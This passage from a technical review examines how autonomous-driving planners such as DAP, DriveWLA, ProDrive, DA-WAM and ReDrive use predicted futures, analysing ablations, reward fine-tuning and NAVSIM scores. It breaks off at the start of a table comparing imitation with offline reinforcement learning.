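Removing an input is the simplest intervention and the easiest to misread, because the network then receives a kind of input that was absent from its training. A drop in the score may mean that the plan depended on the removed information, or only that the network performs worse on unfamiliar input.

*DriveWLA* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests three ways of removing the forecast from a planner. The planner combines a video model that predicts features of the next four seconds, a vision-language model that interprets the scene, and a smaller network that generates the path from both. It scored a PDMS of 90.8 after imitation training. In the first test, the team set the predicted features to zero. In the second, they deleted them, so the path network received only features of past and present frames. In the third, they trained a new planner of the same size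 that never had predicted features. The ForeDrive team ran two of these three tests.

| Test | DriveWLA | ForeDrive |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast as usual | 90.8 | 89.4 |
| Forecast set to zero | 89.7 | 88.0 |
| Forecast deleted | 84.1 | – |
| New planner trained without a forecast | 89.8 | 88.9 |

DriveWLA lost 6.7 points when its forecast was deleted, but a planner trained without one lost only 1.0. Most of the larger drop therefore comes from disrupting the trained network, not from the value of the forecast. Wang and colleagues note that deletion also changes the structure of the network's attention. Attention mixes the available features in proportions that add up to one. If the predicted features normally receive 40 per cent of the weight, deleting them increases the weights on the remaining features by two thirds, and the later layers receive a mixture unlike any in training. Setting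 the predicted features to zero instead keeps the change smaller, because they still take up some of the weight but contribute nothing.

Zeroing the forecast and deleting it had opposite effects on safety. When the forecast was zeroed, DriveWLA drove more slowly and kept slightly safer gaps. Its progress score fell from 84.0 to 81.2, and its time-to-collision score rose from 97.2 to 97.8. ForeDrive changed in the same way. When the forecast was deleted, DriveWLA's time-to-collision score fell to 93.2, and its score for staying on the road fell from 97.7 to 93.6. Someone who ran only the zeroing test could conclude that the forecast makes the planner drive less cautiously, while someone who ran only the deletion test could conclude that it keeps the planner safe.

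The same problem affects planners with explicit forecasts. Distelzweig and colleagues found that PDM-Closed's score fell from 92.8 to 41.1 without its forecast, whereas Dauner and colleagues reported a fall of only 6 points for the same planner. The results probably differ because masking every future position also hides the other cars from the collision check, while a milder removal would treat them as standing still.

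Training a new planner without the forecast avoids unfamiliar inputs, but the new planner can learn to get the same information from the camera images. It may therefore perform almost as well even if the original planner relied heavily on its forecast. Replacing the forecast with one that looks ordinary, such as a forecast from another scene, is more informative because the original planner was trained on similar features, although not in combination with the current scene.

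Wang and colleagues also tested whether the predicted features contain a forecast of other road users. They trained a small network to correct a standard motion predictor, which uses each object's past positions. The average error for moving objects over four seconds was 1.77 metres with the predicted features zeroed, 1.64 metres with the features from before imitation training, and 1.60 metres with those from after it. The features therefore add information that past positions do not supply. Imitation training did not erase this information and may have improved it slightly.

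Wang and colleagues ran all of these tests on the imitation-trained planner, before the reward fine-tuning that raised its PDMS to 92.3. The fine-tuning changed only the network that generates the path, so the predicted features stayed the same. They do not report zeroing these features again after fine-tuning, which would have shown whether rewards had made the path depend more on the forecast.

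## The experiment in which the claim was made: the DAP planner

Ye and colleagues concluded that reward fine-tuning strengthens the coupling between the forecast and the plan but, like the DriveWLA team, did not test how it changes the plan's response to an altered forecast. Their planner, DAP, would suit such a test because its forecast is a map that an experimenter can view and edit.

### Turning the scene and the path into tokens

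DAP first converts camera images into a top-down semantic map, a grid whose cells have labels such as road, lane centre or vehicle. Ye and colleagues took the network for this step from the TransFuser planner and trained it further on their own data. Their results table lists DAP as a camera-only planner, but they also write that this network fuses several kinds of sensor data, and the original TransFuser combines cameras with laser scans.

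A second network compresses the map. It shrinks the grid by a factor of 16 in each direction and replaces the features of each remaining cell with the closest entry in a learned list of 512 or 1,024 vectors, called a codebook. The position of that entry in the list is a token, so the map becomes a short sequence of integers. A decoder can turn the tokens back into a map. The predicted maps capture the road layout and the main movements of other road users, but they can lose small obstacles, distant pedestrians and the exact outlines of vehicles.

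The ego path also becomes a sequence of tokens. Each token represents one action, which consists of the path's curvature and the acceleration over one time step. The NAVSIM model works at two steps per second, so a four-second plan has eight actions.

Ye and colleagues chose pairs of curvature and acceleration because they describe a path compactly. In their tests on nuPlan data, a grid of 1,146 pairs reproduced recorded paths with an average error of 0.43 metres over four seconds, while a grid of positions and headings needed 45,056 tokens for an error of 0.49 metres. They also described paths accurately as sums of cosine waves, but each wave runs through the whole path, so no token corresponds to the action at one moment. DAP needs a token for each action because it alternates between predicting the map and choosing an action.

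A finer grid doesn't necessarily give a better planner. A grid of 14,592 pairs reduced the reconstruction error to 0.27 metres, but the planner trained on it had an average error of 0.61 metres over two seconds, compared with 0.42 to 0.45 metres for planners trained on the three coarser grids.

These grids also limit how hard the planner can brake. The narrow ones allow a deceleration of at most 1.3 metres per second squared and the wide ones 1.9, which covers more than 99 per cent of the recorded driving. In the cut-in described earlier, a planner that waits two seconds must brake at 2.5, which none of the grids allows. With a limit of 1.9 it has to start braking within about 1.7 seconds, and with a limit of 1.3 within about 1.1 seconds. A planner with such a grid therefore has more to gain from anticipating the cut-in than one that can brake harder.

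### Predicting the map first and the action second

A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, reads the tokens for the recent past and continues the sequence. At each future step it predicts all the tokens of the next map in parallel and then one action token. With $B_t$ for the map tokens at step $t$, $A_t$ for the action, and $H$ for the number of future steps, the model represents

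$$p(B_{1:H}, A_{1:H} \mid o) = \prod_{t=1}^{H} p(B_t \mid o, B_{<t}, A_{<t})\; p(A_t \mid o, B_{\le t}, A_{<t}).$$

The last factor is the step-by-step version of $p(a \mid o, o')$, so the network can use the predicted map when it chooses each action. It can also use the observation and the planner's previous actions, and it can learn to give the map tokens little weight.

With asterisks for recorded values, and $j$ to number the tokens within a map, the two-part supervised loss given earlier becomes

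$$\mathcal{L} = -\lambda_{\text{path}} \sum_{t} \log p(A_t^{*} \mid \cdot) \;-\; \lambda_{\text{scene}} \sum_{t}\sum_{j} \log p(B_{t,j}^{*} \mid \cdot).$$

Each scene provides only eight targets for the path loss, while each predicted map provides many for the scene loss. This is part of the reason DAP predicts the map. Ye and colleagues argue that the ego path alone provides supervision too sparse for a network to keep improving as the training data grow.

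### Fine-tuning with a critic and weighted cloning

The second training stage adds offline reinforcement learning, with rewards for staying near the lane centre, keeping clear of obstacles and driving comfortably. Ye and colleagues call the method SAC-BC, for soft actor-critic with behaviour cloning, a combination that Waymo researchers had earlier used in a simulator. DAP treats only the action tokens as actions, and the map tokens keep their supervised targets, so the rewards don't train the model to make its forecast more useful for planning. If fine-tuning strengthens the coupling between forecast and plan, it must do so mainly by changing how the planner uses the map tokens to choose an action.

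DAP trains two critics, $Q_1$ and $Q_2$, and uses the lower of their two estimates, which counteracts the tendency to overrate actions. With $c_t$ for the context at step $t$, meaning the tokens available when the planner chooses action $A_t$, and $y_t$ for the target built from the rewards, the critics minimise

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{2}\big(Q_i(c_t, A_t) - y_t\big)^2 + \alpha_{\text{cql}} \sum_{i=1}^{2}\Big[\log \sum_a e^{Q_i(c_t,a)} - Q_i(c_t, A_t)\Big].$$

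The first term moves the estimate towards the target, and the second is the conservative penalty described earlier.

The actor, which is the planner $\pi$, minimises

$$\alpha \sum_a \pi(a \mid c_t)\log \pi(a \mid c_t) - \sum_a \pi(a \mid c_t)\,\min_i Q_i(c_t, a).$$

The first sum penalises the planner for putting all its probability on one action. The second sum is the expected value of the planner's actions, so minimising the loss raises that value. Because the list of actions is finite, the method can sum over all of them exactly instead of sampling a few. Every action therefore receives a value in every training frame, including actions that no driver took.

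The third loss is behaviour cloning with a weight for each frame. The weight depends on the advantage of the human's action $A_t^{*}$, which is its value minus the average value of the planner's own choices:

$$\text{Adv}_t = \min_i Q_i(c_t, A_t^{*}) - \sum_a \pi(a \mid c_t)\,\min_i Q_i(c_t,a), \qquad w_t = e^{\text{Adv}_t/\lambda_{\text{awac}}}.$$

The loss for a frame is $-w_t \log \pi(A_t^{*} \mid c_t)$. Suppose the human eases off before a cut-in, and the critics' estimates are 8 for easing off and 5 for holding speed. If the planner eases off with a probability of 0.2, its average value is 0.2 × 8 + 0.8 × 5 = 5.6, and the advantage of easing off is 2.4. With $\lambda_{\text{awac}}$ = 1, the frame's weight $w_t$ is about 11. On an empty road, where the likely actions have about the same value, the weight is close to 1. If 5 per cent of frames resemble the cut-in and the rest resemble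 the empty road, the cut-in frames make up about 37 per cent of the total weight.

This weighting directly addresses the redundancy problem by making the frames in which a forecast could help count for more, without needing a better action than the human's. The effect fades as the planner improves, since at a probability of 0.9 the advantage is only 0.3 and the weight 1.35. But the weighting works only if the critics already value easing off more than holding speed in that frame. They can learn this from the predicted map, but they can also learn it from the other car's movement in recent maps, in which case the forecast stays redundant.

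Ye and colleagues say the cloning term keeps the planner close to the imitation-trained policy, but their formula uses the recorded human action instead.

### The smoothing step

After the transformer has produced a path, DAP adjusts it without using a neural network. The reason is that curvature and acceleration tokens can miss small movements or switch abruptly, which makes the path zigzag. For each waypoint, the method finds a nearby lane centre on a map of lane-centre likelihood. It then computes sideways shifts $\Delta\ell$ by minimising

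$$\lVert \Delta \ell - (\ell^{\text{lane}} - \ell)\rVert^2 + w_1 \lVert D_1 \Delta \ell\rVert^2 + w_2 \lVert D_2 \Delta \ell\rVert^2 .$$

Here $\ell$ is the waypoints' sideways position, $\ell^{\text{lane}}$ is the lane centre's, and $D_1$ and $D_2$ measure how unevenly the shift varies along the path. A similar calculation smooths the distances along the lane, and the method then recomputes the headings.

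The formula has no term for obstacles. Suppose the planner passes a row of parked cars by driving steadily half a metre to the left of the lane centre. Shifting every waypoint half a metre to the right makes all three terms zero, so the smoothing puts the ego vehicle back in the middle of the lane. The smoothing would only partly undo a short swerve, because the last two terms penalise a shift that changes quickly. Ye and colleagues write that the step preserves the planner's intent, which is true when the planned path follows the lane centre but not when it is offset to pass parked cars.

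The ablation does not include DAP without the smoothing, so the smoothing's contribution to the score is unknown. It probably improves comfort and helps keep the car on the road. If it is also applied to the imitation-only model's paths, it may hide some of the effect of fine-tuning, because it pulls both models' paths towards the same lane centres.

### What the ablation measured

The comparison behind the claim used 20,000 training scenes, about a fifth of the 103,000 samples in *NAVSIM*'s training set:

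| Model trained on 20,000 scenes | PDMS |
|---|---|
| Path tokens only, imitation | 82.8 |
| Map and path tokens, imitation | 84.6 |
| Map and path tokens, SAC-BC | 85.4 |

Predicting the map added 1.8 points and the rewards added 0.8. On a test set of 12,147 scenes, a gain of 0.8 points is equivalent to raising about 97 scenes from a score of zero to a perfect score.

The larger gain is weak evidence about coupling. The path-only model gets no training signal from the map and cannot use a predicted map when choosing an action, and either difference could explain the 1.8 points. In the robotics experiment by Yuan and colleagues, nearly all of the benefit came from the training signal.

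Longer training could account for some of the smaller gain. Ye and colleagues trained DAP by imitation for four epochs, or passes through the data, and then with the full objective until epoch 16. They do not state how long they trained the imitation-only model in the ablation. If they stopped after four epochs, the fine-tuned model had four times as much training, and its later epochs also included the cloning loss and the supervised map loss.

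The gain could also be due to chance, because the table gives a single score for each model. In *ExecDiffuser*, Pei, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained one planner on NAVSIM with five different random seeds. Its PDMS ranged from 92.2 to 92.9, with a standard deviation of 0.29. If DAP varied as much, the difference between two single runs would have a standard deviation of about 0.41, and chance alone would produce a gap of at least 0.8 about one time in twenty. But the spread depends on the planner. In *CLOVER* (2026), three runs of one planner differed by less than 0.02 points, and if DAP varied that little, the gain would clearly be real. DAP's spread could also be larger than either, because it learned from fewer scenes and its critics learn from their own estimates.

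The same table hints at the size of DAP's variation. A second set of models, which tests the amount of data and the form of the map tokens, includes one trained on 20,000 scenes with the ordinary settings. It scored 85.8, not 85.4:

| Training scenes | Codebook size | Map shrunk 16 times | Map shrunk 32 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 512 | 85.8 | 85.7 |
| 50,000 | 512 | 87.7 | 86.1 |
| 80,000 | 512 | 88.7 | 86.4 |
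| 80,000 | 1,024 | 90.0 | 86.6 |

The table does not explain the 0.4-point gap between 85.8 and 85.4. The two models may differ in a setting such as the smoothing step, or they may be two runs of the same model. If they are two runs, repeating the training changed the score by half as much as the rewards did.

Ye and colleagues conclude that SAC-BC "consistently" improves on behaviour cloning, but the table contains only one such comparison. They did not repeat it on 50,000 or 80,000 scenes. The gain could be larger or smaller there, because more recordings contain more cut-ins for imitation to learn from, which would shrink the advantage of using rewards, but also provide more training data for the critics.

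The second table shows that DAP plans better with more detailed map tokens. Coarser maps lowered its score by only 0.1 points with 20,000 scenes but by 2.3 points with 80,000. But the tokens describe the present scene as well as the predicted one, and more detail about the present road would help even a planner that ignored its forecast.

### From a score to a claim about coupling

The ablation lists only total scores, which makes the 0.8-point gain hard to interpret. Two of the three rewards, for the lane centre and for comfort, do not involve other road users. If the planner gained the 0.8 points by leaving the road less often, it would be no more dependent on a traffic forecast. Separate scores for collisions and time to collision, before and after fine-tuning, would have helped show where the gain came from.

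Ye and colleagues interpret the gain as better "closed-loop correction" and also describe improved closed-loop interaction. The test could not have detected either improvement, because it runs the planner only once per scene, in replayed traffic. Cao and colleagues note that NAVSIM's first version also does not account for causal confusion.

The full model, trained on 80,000 scenes with the larger codebook, scored 90.0 on PDMS and 85.6 on the extended score of NAVSIM's second version. Of the earlier planners in the paper's comparison, only DriveVLA-W0 had a higher PDMS, at 90.2. Later planners have scored higher on PDMS. Pei and colleagues' planner averages 92.6, and CLOVER's reaches 94.5, close to the human drivers' 94.8.

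The extended score shows where DAP improves on TransFuser, which plans without predicting future maps:

| | TransFuser, version 1 | DAP, version 1 | TransFuser, version 2 | DAP, version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding collisions | 97.7 | 98.1 | 96.9 | 97.1 |
| Time to collision | 92.8 | 97.7 | 95.4 | 95.7 |
| Staying on the road | 92.8 | 97.9 | 89.9 | 95.2 |
| Progress | 79.2 | 86.8 | 87.1 | 88.4 |
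| Total | 84.0 | 90.0 | 76.7 | 85.6 |

On version 2, DAP scores almost the same as TransFuser on the two items that depend on other road users, and most of its lead comes from staying on the road. On version 1, it also has a large lead in time to collision. The two versions apply their rules differently, and TransFuser's version 2 scores may come from the scoring code that contained the bug described earlier. The comparison is also between two different planners, not one planner before and after fine-tuning. Still, the version 2 result would be surprising for a planner whose strength is reacting to predicted traffic.

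Ye and colleagues say DAP trails MeanFuser, the best planner on version 2, mainly because of extended comfort, where DAP scores 70.3 and MeanFuser 88.2. Extended comfort has a weight of 2 out of 16, so it explains about 2.2 points of the 3.9-point gap. Much of the rest probably comes from the terms for collisions and leaving the road, which multiply the whole score.

Ye and colleagues do not say whether they used version 2's ordinary test or its harder two-stage test. They almost certainly used the ordinary one, because their comparison lists DiffusionDrive at 84.5, which is its score on that test. DAP's ability to recover once it is off the human's path therefore remains untested.

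The paper's other results do not show the effect of rewards. The nuScenes model was trained by imitation alone. On nuPlan, DAP's open-loop score on Val14 was 91.0, compared with 86 for PDM-Open, the planner that gets no information about other vehicles. The paper gives no closed-loop nuPlan score, which would matter because PDM-Open performs far worse in closed loop.

The remaining evidence is pictures that show DAP's planned paths beside its predicted maps and the recorded ones. Ye and colleagues describe a "strong consistency" between the predicted environment and the planned motion. An accurate forecast and an accurate path will look consistent even if neither influences the other, because both match the same recording. The pictures show only the finished model, so we cannot tell from them whether fine-tuning changed anything. Scenes in which the forecast was wrong would be more informative,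 because a path that followed a wrong forecast would suggest that the two are coupled.

### An experiment that would test the claim

Such a test is easier with DAP than with the models in *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving*, because DAP's predicted map is a separate set of tokens rather than a pattern in internal features. An experimenter could take a scene with a car in the next lane, decode the predicted maps, move the car into the ego lane over the following steps, and convert the edited maps back into tokens. The transformer would then generate its actions using the edited tokens instead of its own predictions, with the images, past maps, ego motion and route command unchanged.

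Converting a map to tokens and back can change a few tokens, so the edited maps should be compared with unedited maps that have gone through the same conversion. Moving a distant car that cannot affect the ego vehicle would show how much the plan reacts to any change at all. If the model draws each future map around the ego vehicle's position at that moment, the experimenter would also have to redraw the maps as the plan changes. Otherwise, the road's motion across the maps would still reveal the ego vehicle's speed in the original plan.

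The comparison would need three models: one trained by imitation for four epochs, one by imitation for 16, and one with SAC-BC for 16 in total. Each would need several training runs, and the smoothing step should be off, since it moves the final path towards lane centres whatever the other cars do.

The plan's dependence on the forecast is how far the plan moves when the forecast changes, not how cautious the plan is overall. Suppose the imitation-trained model plans a speed of 15 metres per second after three seconds when the forecast shows the other car staying in its lane, and 14.5 when it shows the cut-in. If the fine-tuned model plans 12 and 11.5, it has become more cautious, but its response to the forecast is still 0.5 metres per second. If it plans 15 and 10, its response has grown tenfold, to 5 metres per second.

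The experimenter could also measure benefit by scoring each plan against traffic that moves as in the edited maps. Another check would be to replace wrong forecasts with tokens made from the actual future and see whether the plan improves. With 1,000 edited scenes per model, the experiment could detect a difference of about 4 percentage points in how often the plan responds correctly. The earlier probing study, with roughly 60 cases per model, could detect only differences of about 18 points or more.

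A simpler experiment, which needs no edited maps, would be to fine-tune a path-only model with the same rewards, the combination that the ablation left out. If its score also rose by about 0.8 points, from 82.8 to 83.6, the rewards would work just as well without a predicted map, and the PDMS gain would be no evidence of tighter coupling. A much smaller rise would suggest that the rewards help partly through the forecast, although learning to predict the map could also produce this pattern by giving the model better features.

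## Connecting forecast and plan without rewards

A planner may ignore its forecast because of how the two are connected, rather than because the planner learned by imitation. Several teams have tested other connections without using reinforcement learning. In some designs, the planner receives the forecast as an input while the vehicle drives. In others, the network learns to predict the future only during training, and the vehicle drives without the prediction.

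### Planning from predicted features

Mei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-Centric 4D Occupancy Forecasting and Planning via Implicit Residual World Models*, compared both uses of the forecast in one planner, IR-WM. It converts camera images into top-down features of the present scene, $S_0$. For each later step $t$, it predicts only how the features change,

$$S_t = S_{t-1} + \Delta S_t ,$$

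because most of the background stays the same. The predicted change also depends on the ego path up to that step. A further output turns the features into a three-dimensional occupancy map with labels such as car, pedestrian and road surface.

The team trained three versions:

- The decoupled version plans the whole path from $S_0$, so the forecast is only a training signal.
- The semi-coupled version plans one position from $S_t$, predicts the features for the next step, and repeats.
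- The tightly coupled version also uses the predicted occupancy map to pick the safest of several rough paths, which it then refines.

| Version | Error at 1 s (m) | Error at 2 s (m) | Error at 3 s (m) | Average (m) | Computing time (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decoupled | 0.29 | 0.78 | 1.55 | 0.87 | 558 |
| Semi-coupled | 0.23 | 0.51 | 0.85 | 0.53 | 706 |
| Tightly coupled | 0.23 | 0.50 | 0.84 | 0.52 | 764 |

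These are open-loop errors on nuScenes. All three versions forecast occupancy about equally well, so forecast quality does not explain the difference in error. The predicted features reduced the average error by 0.34 metres, and the gap grew with time, as expected if the forecast helps the planner look ahead. The explicit occupancy map gave almost no improvement.

However, the decoupled version differs from the others in more than its access to the forecast. It outputs all positions at once, while the others plan step by step and update the features after each step. The forecasting network also receives the ego vehicle's recent path, so its features may give the planner better information about the vehicle's motion. The audit by Li and colleagues showed that this information matters a great deal on nuScenes. The decoupled version of IR-WM did slightly worse than holding speed and going straight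 (0.83 metres), which suggests that it had a poor estimate of the vehicle's speed.

A fairer control would plan step by step and receive the ego path, but would repeat the present features instead of predicting new ones. Forecasting at run time also adds 148 milliseconds of computing, during which a car at 15 metres per second travels 2.2 metres.

### Using the forecast to choose among paths

A forecast can also help a planner choose between paths it has already proposed. In *ProDrive* (Fu, Gan and colleagues, 2026), the planner proposes 64 paths, and a second network predicts how a top-down view of the scene would change if the vehicle followed each one. This network receives both the path and the planner's internal features for it, which contain scene information that the path's coordinates lack.

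From the predicted scene, the network estimates how close the path is to a human's ($R_{\text{im}}$) and how it would do on each part of PDMS. It then combines the estimates into

$$R = w_0 \log R_{\text{im}} + w_1 \log S_{\text{NC}} + w_2 \log S_{\text{DAC}} + w_3 \log\left(5S_{\text{TTC}} + 2S_{\text{C}} + 5S_{\text{EP}}\right),$$

where each $S$ is the estimate for one part of PDMS and the $w$ are weights. The vehicle follows the path with the highest total.

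In the cut-in example, suppose the network estimates collision scores of 0.1 for holding speed and 0.95 for easing off, and progress scores of 1 and 0.8. If all weights and all other estimates are 1, holding speed totals log 0.1 + log 12, or about 0.2, and easing off totals log 0.95 + log 11, or about 2.3, so the planner eases off. If the forecast missed the cut-in, the two collision estimates would be equal and the planner would hold speed. The forecast can therefore change the plan directly.

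ProDrive trains its scoring networks with supervised learning to predict simulator scores, so it is not a pure imitation planner. Like a reward, these scores indicate which paths would collide, but learning to predict them does not directly make high-scoring paths more probable.

Fu and colleagues removed parts of the design one at a time:

| Version | PDMS | Avoiding collisions | Time to collision | Progress |
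|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 86.6 | 98.0 | 93.7 | 80.7 |
| Forecast does not receive planner features | 85.5 | 97.8 | 93.0 | 80.3 |
| Scoring errors do not adjust the planner | 85.8 | 97.6 | 93.1 | 80.3 |
| No forecasting network | 83.5 | 94.9 | 90.8 | 79.5 |

Without the forecasting network, the PDMS fell by 3.1 points and the planner had more collisions. A small network replaced it and scored each path from an encoding of the path alone. The forecasting network receives its own camera and laser-scan input, so removing it also took away a view of the present scene. The experiment cannot separate the effect of losing that view from that of losing the forecast.

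The smaller drops are also hard to interpret. When the forecast no longer received planner features, some training losses rose sharply partway through, so the lower score may reflect unstable training rather than a weaker connection.

### A separate forecast for each path

Zhong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DA-WAM*, ran the control that ProDrive lacks. Their planner proposes 32 paths and computes a small set of features for each, meant to represent the future that would follow from it. A scoring network combines these with the path and the present scene, and learns from simulator scores as ProDrive's does. The team trained four versions:

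| The scoring network receives | PDMS | Avoiding collisions | Time to collision | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No forecast | 93.31 | 98.45 | 95.48 | 91.36 |
| Features trained to match the present scene | 93.25 | 98.44 | 95.49 | 91.38 |
| One forecast shared by all paths | 92.81 | 99.02 | 96.54 | 88.68 |
| A separate forecast for each path | 93.46 | 98.88 | 96.33 | 90.47 |

Here every version receives the present scene as input, and the forecast adds 0.15 points, less than the variation between training runs that Pei and colleagues found for their planner. Much of ProDrive's 3.1 points may therefore have come from its extra view of the scene.

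The planner's driving style changed even though its total score barely did. With separate forecasts, it passed the time-to-collision test in about 100 more of the 12,146 test scenes but made less progress. The two parts have equal weight in PDMS, so the 0.85-point gain in time-to-collision and the 0.89-point loss in progress nearly cancel. In ForeDrive and DriveWLA, by contrast, zeroing the forecast made the planner slower, so the effect of a forecast on caution varies between planners.

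The shared forecast produced the safest driving and the least progress. This is probably because a single forecast can show that a car may cut in but not which paths would avoid it, so the scoring network favours slow paths in general. Separate forecasts recovered 1.8 points of progress with almost the same safety.

These forecasts extend only half a second ahead. In the cut-in example, the gap closes by 2.5 metres in that time, and the collision is three seconds away. Training the planner to predict two seconds ahead lowered its PDMS to 92.79, below that of the version that represented only the present. The gain therefore probably does not come from anticipating distant events.

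A recording also contains only one future, so training compares the forecast with the recorded scene only for the path closest to the human's. The features for the other 31 paths are trained only on the planning scores, which don't test whether the features describe what would have happened. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure how much information about the future these features contain.

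Other parts of the design affected the PDMS far more. With one proposed path instead of 32, it was 87.11. Letting the image network adapt to driving, instead of keeping it fixed, added 1.5 points. In a final supervised stage, the team trained the scoring network to rank a safe path above unsafe paths that run close to the human's. This stage addressed the problem that paths with equal loss can carry unequal risk, and it raised the PDMS to 93.7.

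### Losses that involve both forecast and plan

A supervised loss can also penalise a planned path for coming too close to the predicted paths of others. Seo, Jeon and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Prediction and Planning via Conflict-Aware Disjoint Parameter Training*, tested such a loss, mainly on robots moving through crowds of pedestrians. One shared network processes the scene. Two separate outputs then produce the robot's path $\tau$ and the predicted paths $\hat Y$ of the pedestrians. With $\tau^*$ for the recorded path of the robot, the planning loss is

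$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{plan}} = \text{distance}(\tau, \tau^*) + \lambda\,\big[\,C(\tau, \hat Y) - C(\tau^*, \hat Y)\,\big].$$

The paper prints the two costs in the opposite order, which would reward collisions, so this is probably a misprint. The cost $C$ adds up a penalty over time for each pedestrian and keeps the largest total. At a distance $d$ from the pedestrian, with a safe distance $r$ and a buffer $b$, the penalty is

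$$\phi(d) = \begin{cases} r - d + b/2 & d < r \\ (r + b - d)^2 / (2b) & r \le d < r + b \\ 0 & d \ge r + b. \end{cases}$$

If $r$ is 2 metres and $b$ is 1 metre, a planned position 1 metre from a predicted pedestrian gives a loss of 1.5, and one 2.5 metres away gives 0.125. Moving away from the pedestrian therefore lowers this part of the loss, whereas squared error treats moves toward and away from the pedestrian alike.

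This loss had little effect by itself. Joint training gave a collision rate of 1.89 per cent without the collision cost and 1.88 per cent with it, a difference of about one collision in 6,341 test samples. The comparison also changed the forecasting half of the training, which alternated with the planning half and used its own collision cost.

The model computes the forecast and the plan in parallel, so the loss does not make the forecast a run-time input to the plan either. The planning output can learn to keep clear of places where pedestrians usually go, but editing the predicted paths would not change the plan.

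In a further experiment, the joint model's plans became safer while its forecasts became less accurate. The team continued training the model for planning alone, with the collision cost calculated from fixed forecasts. The collision rate fell from 1.88 to 0.78 per cent, while the model's own prediction error tripled from 0.65 to 1.98 metres.

Seo and colleagues attribute the problem to prediction and planning competing for the same weights in a small network. They assign each weight to one task, train the two sets separately, and then merge only the most important changes. The merged model had a collision rate of 0.91 per cent and a prediction error of 0.60 metres. When they let the two sets of weights overlap by 30 per cent, the collision rate rose from 1.01 to 1.16 per cent. In a compact planner, forecasting may therefore compete with planning instead of supporting it.

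The evidence for cars is more limited. With the same separation, the closed-loop driving score of HiP-AD, a camera planner, rose from 85.90 to 86.57 on part of Bench2Drive, while its open-loop collision rate stayed at 0.16 per cent. That test grouped motion prediction with object detection and mapping, so it does not isolate the effect of the forecast.

*PHYSWAM* (2026) describes a different shared loss. The model jointly generates future video, the distance to each visible surface, and the ego vehicle's motion. The loss uses the generated motion to place the generated surfaces in a common map, then compares them with laser scans placed using the recorded motion.

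Suppose a parked van is 30 metres ahead. The human drives 10 metres, leaving the van 20 metres away. If the model generates 12 metres of motion and a remaining distance of 20 metres, it places the van 32 metres from the starting point, an error of 2 metres. If it generates 12 and 18 metres, the total is the correct 30 metres, although both numbers are wrong. Separate losses on distance and motion still penalise each mistake.

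This loss ties the plan to the predicted view, but it does not teach the vehicle to react to other road users, because the target is still the human's recorded motion. The model reached a reported PDMS of 91.4 without reinforcement learning or a scoring network. It samples several paths and picks a representative one using only the distances between them. If six of ten sampled paths hold speed and four ease off, it would normally hold speed. This selection rule therefore suits routine driving better than a cut-in that only some of the sampled paths account for.

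### Forecasting only during training

Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ReDrive*, deliberately removed the forecast from the vehicle. Their planner consists of an image network and a path generator. A third network, the predictor, exists only during training, which has three stages:

1. The image network learns from driving videos by filling in the features of masked regions.
2. The image network learns two tasks together: helping the path generator reproduce the human path, and helping the predictor forecast the features of the next four frames, given the path the human drove.
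3. The image network and predictor stay fixed. The path generator proposes a path, the predictor forecasts the features that would follow from it, and training adjusts the path so that they match the recorded future.

The third stage is still a form of imitation because its target is the recording, but it can measure an error by how much that error would change the scene instead of by distance alone.

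The complete ReDrive planner reached a PDMS of 91.0, and 90.8 on the extended score of NAVSIM's second version. On the harder two-stage test, it scored 34.4, against 27.5 for DiffusionDrive. Most of that lead comes from the first stage, where ReDrive scored 82.3 and DiffusionDrive 66.7. In the second stage, which starts the vehicle away from the human's path, ReDrive scored 42.3 and DiffusionDrive 40.5.

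Zhu and colleagues measured how much the forecasting task contributes:

| Training of the image network in stage 2 | PDMS |
|---|---|
| Fixed after video training | 85.7 |
| Adjusted by the planning loss | 89.2 |
| Adjusted by the planning and forecasting losses | 89.9 |

The forecasting task added 0.7 points, and the planning loss added 3.5. The third training stage added another 0.3 points.

To test whether the gain comes from the features, the team froze the image network after stage 2 and trained a new path generator on top of it. That planner scored 90.2, compared with 86.7 for one built on the stage 1 image network. The features had improved, but the planning loss could account for most of the improvement. The experiment lacks a control in which the image network is fine-tuned with the planning loss alone and then frozen in the same way.

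Pretraining on video had a larger effect than either. Planners that started from networks pretrained on single images scored 83.9 and 84.4, while one that started from a video network scored 89.9 with four frames and 90.8 with sixteen. Filling in masked parts of a video is also a kind of prediction and requires some knowledge of how things move, which could explain the higher scores. The comparison supports this explanation but doesn't prove it, because the starting networks also differed in other ways.

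Zhu and colleagues also shifted the path given to the predictor sideways, and the forecast changed with it. This shows that the forecast depends on the plan. The reverse is impossible because the planner never receives the forecast.

### Run-time input or training signal

Run-time forecasts helped less in better-controlled comparisons. DA-WAM gained 0.15 points from one, and ForeDrive and DriveWLA lost a point or less when retrained without one. IR-WM and ProDrive gained more, but their forecasts came with other information or a different way of planning. ReDrive did well without a run-time forecast. Forecasting may therefore help mainly by improving a network's internal features, which could also explain much of DAP's gain from predicting the map and the path together.

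Average scores could still hide a benefit in the few scenes where other road users force a change of plan, and DA-WAM's better time-to-collision score hints at this. A direct test would swap the forecasts of two candidate paths, so that the scoring network evaluated holding speed using the future predicted for slowing down. If the ranking did not change, the network would not be using the forecasts to rank the paths. Neither Zhong and colleagues nor Fu and colleagues report such a test.

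Supervised training can still make the plan depend on the forecast, as ForeDrive's response to another scene's forecast showed. The way the forecast is connected to the planner affects how strong this dependence can be.

High scores do not require reinforcement learning either. DA-WAM scored 93.7 without it, compared with 90.0 for DAP after reward fine-tuning, though DA-WAM did learn from simulator scores.

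## Reward fine-tuning on recorded driving

To measure what rewards add, several teams have trained the same planner on a fixed set of recordings with and without them, since planners of different designs differ in too many other ways to show this. The planners usually scored higher with rewards. However, no team replaced the planner's forecast before and after fine-tuning to see how the planned path changed, so evidence about how strongly the path depends on the forecast has to come from which parts of the score improved and from the teams' other measurements.

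### Imitation against offline reinforcement learning

Guillen-Perez trained two copies of a transformer on the same recordings, about 200,000 nine-second scenes from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset. The network outputs an acceleration and a steering angle ten times a second. One copy learned to match the human driver's actions, and the other learned by conservative Q-learning (CQL), the method with a deliberately pessimistic critic. Both copies and two cloned planners with simpler networks then drove in closed loop through 1,000 unseen scenes in the Waymax simulator. The table gives percentages of scenes.

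| Planner | Success | Collision | Left the road | Reached the goal |
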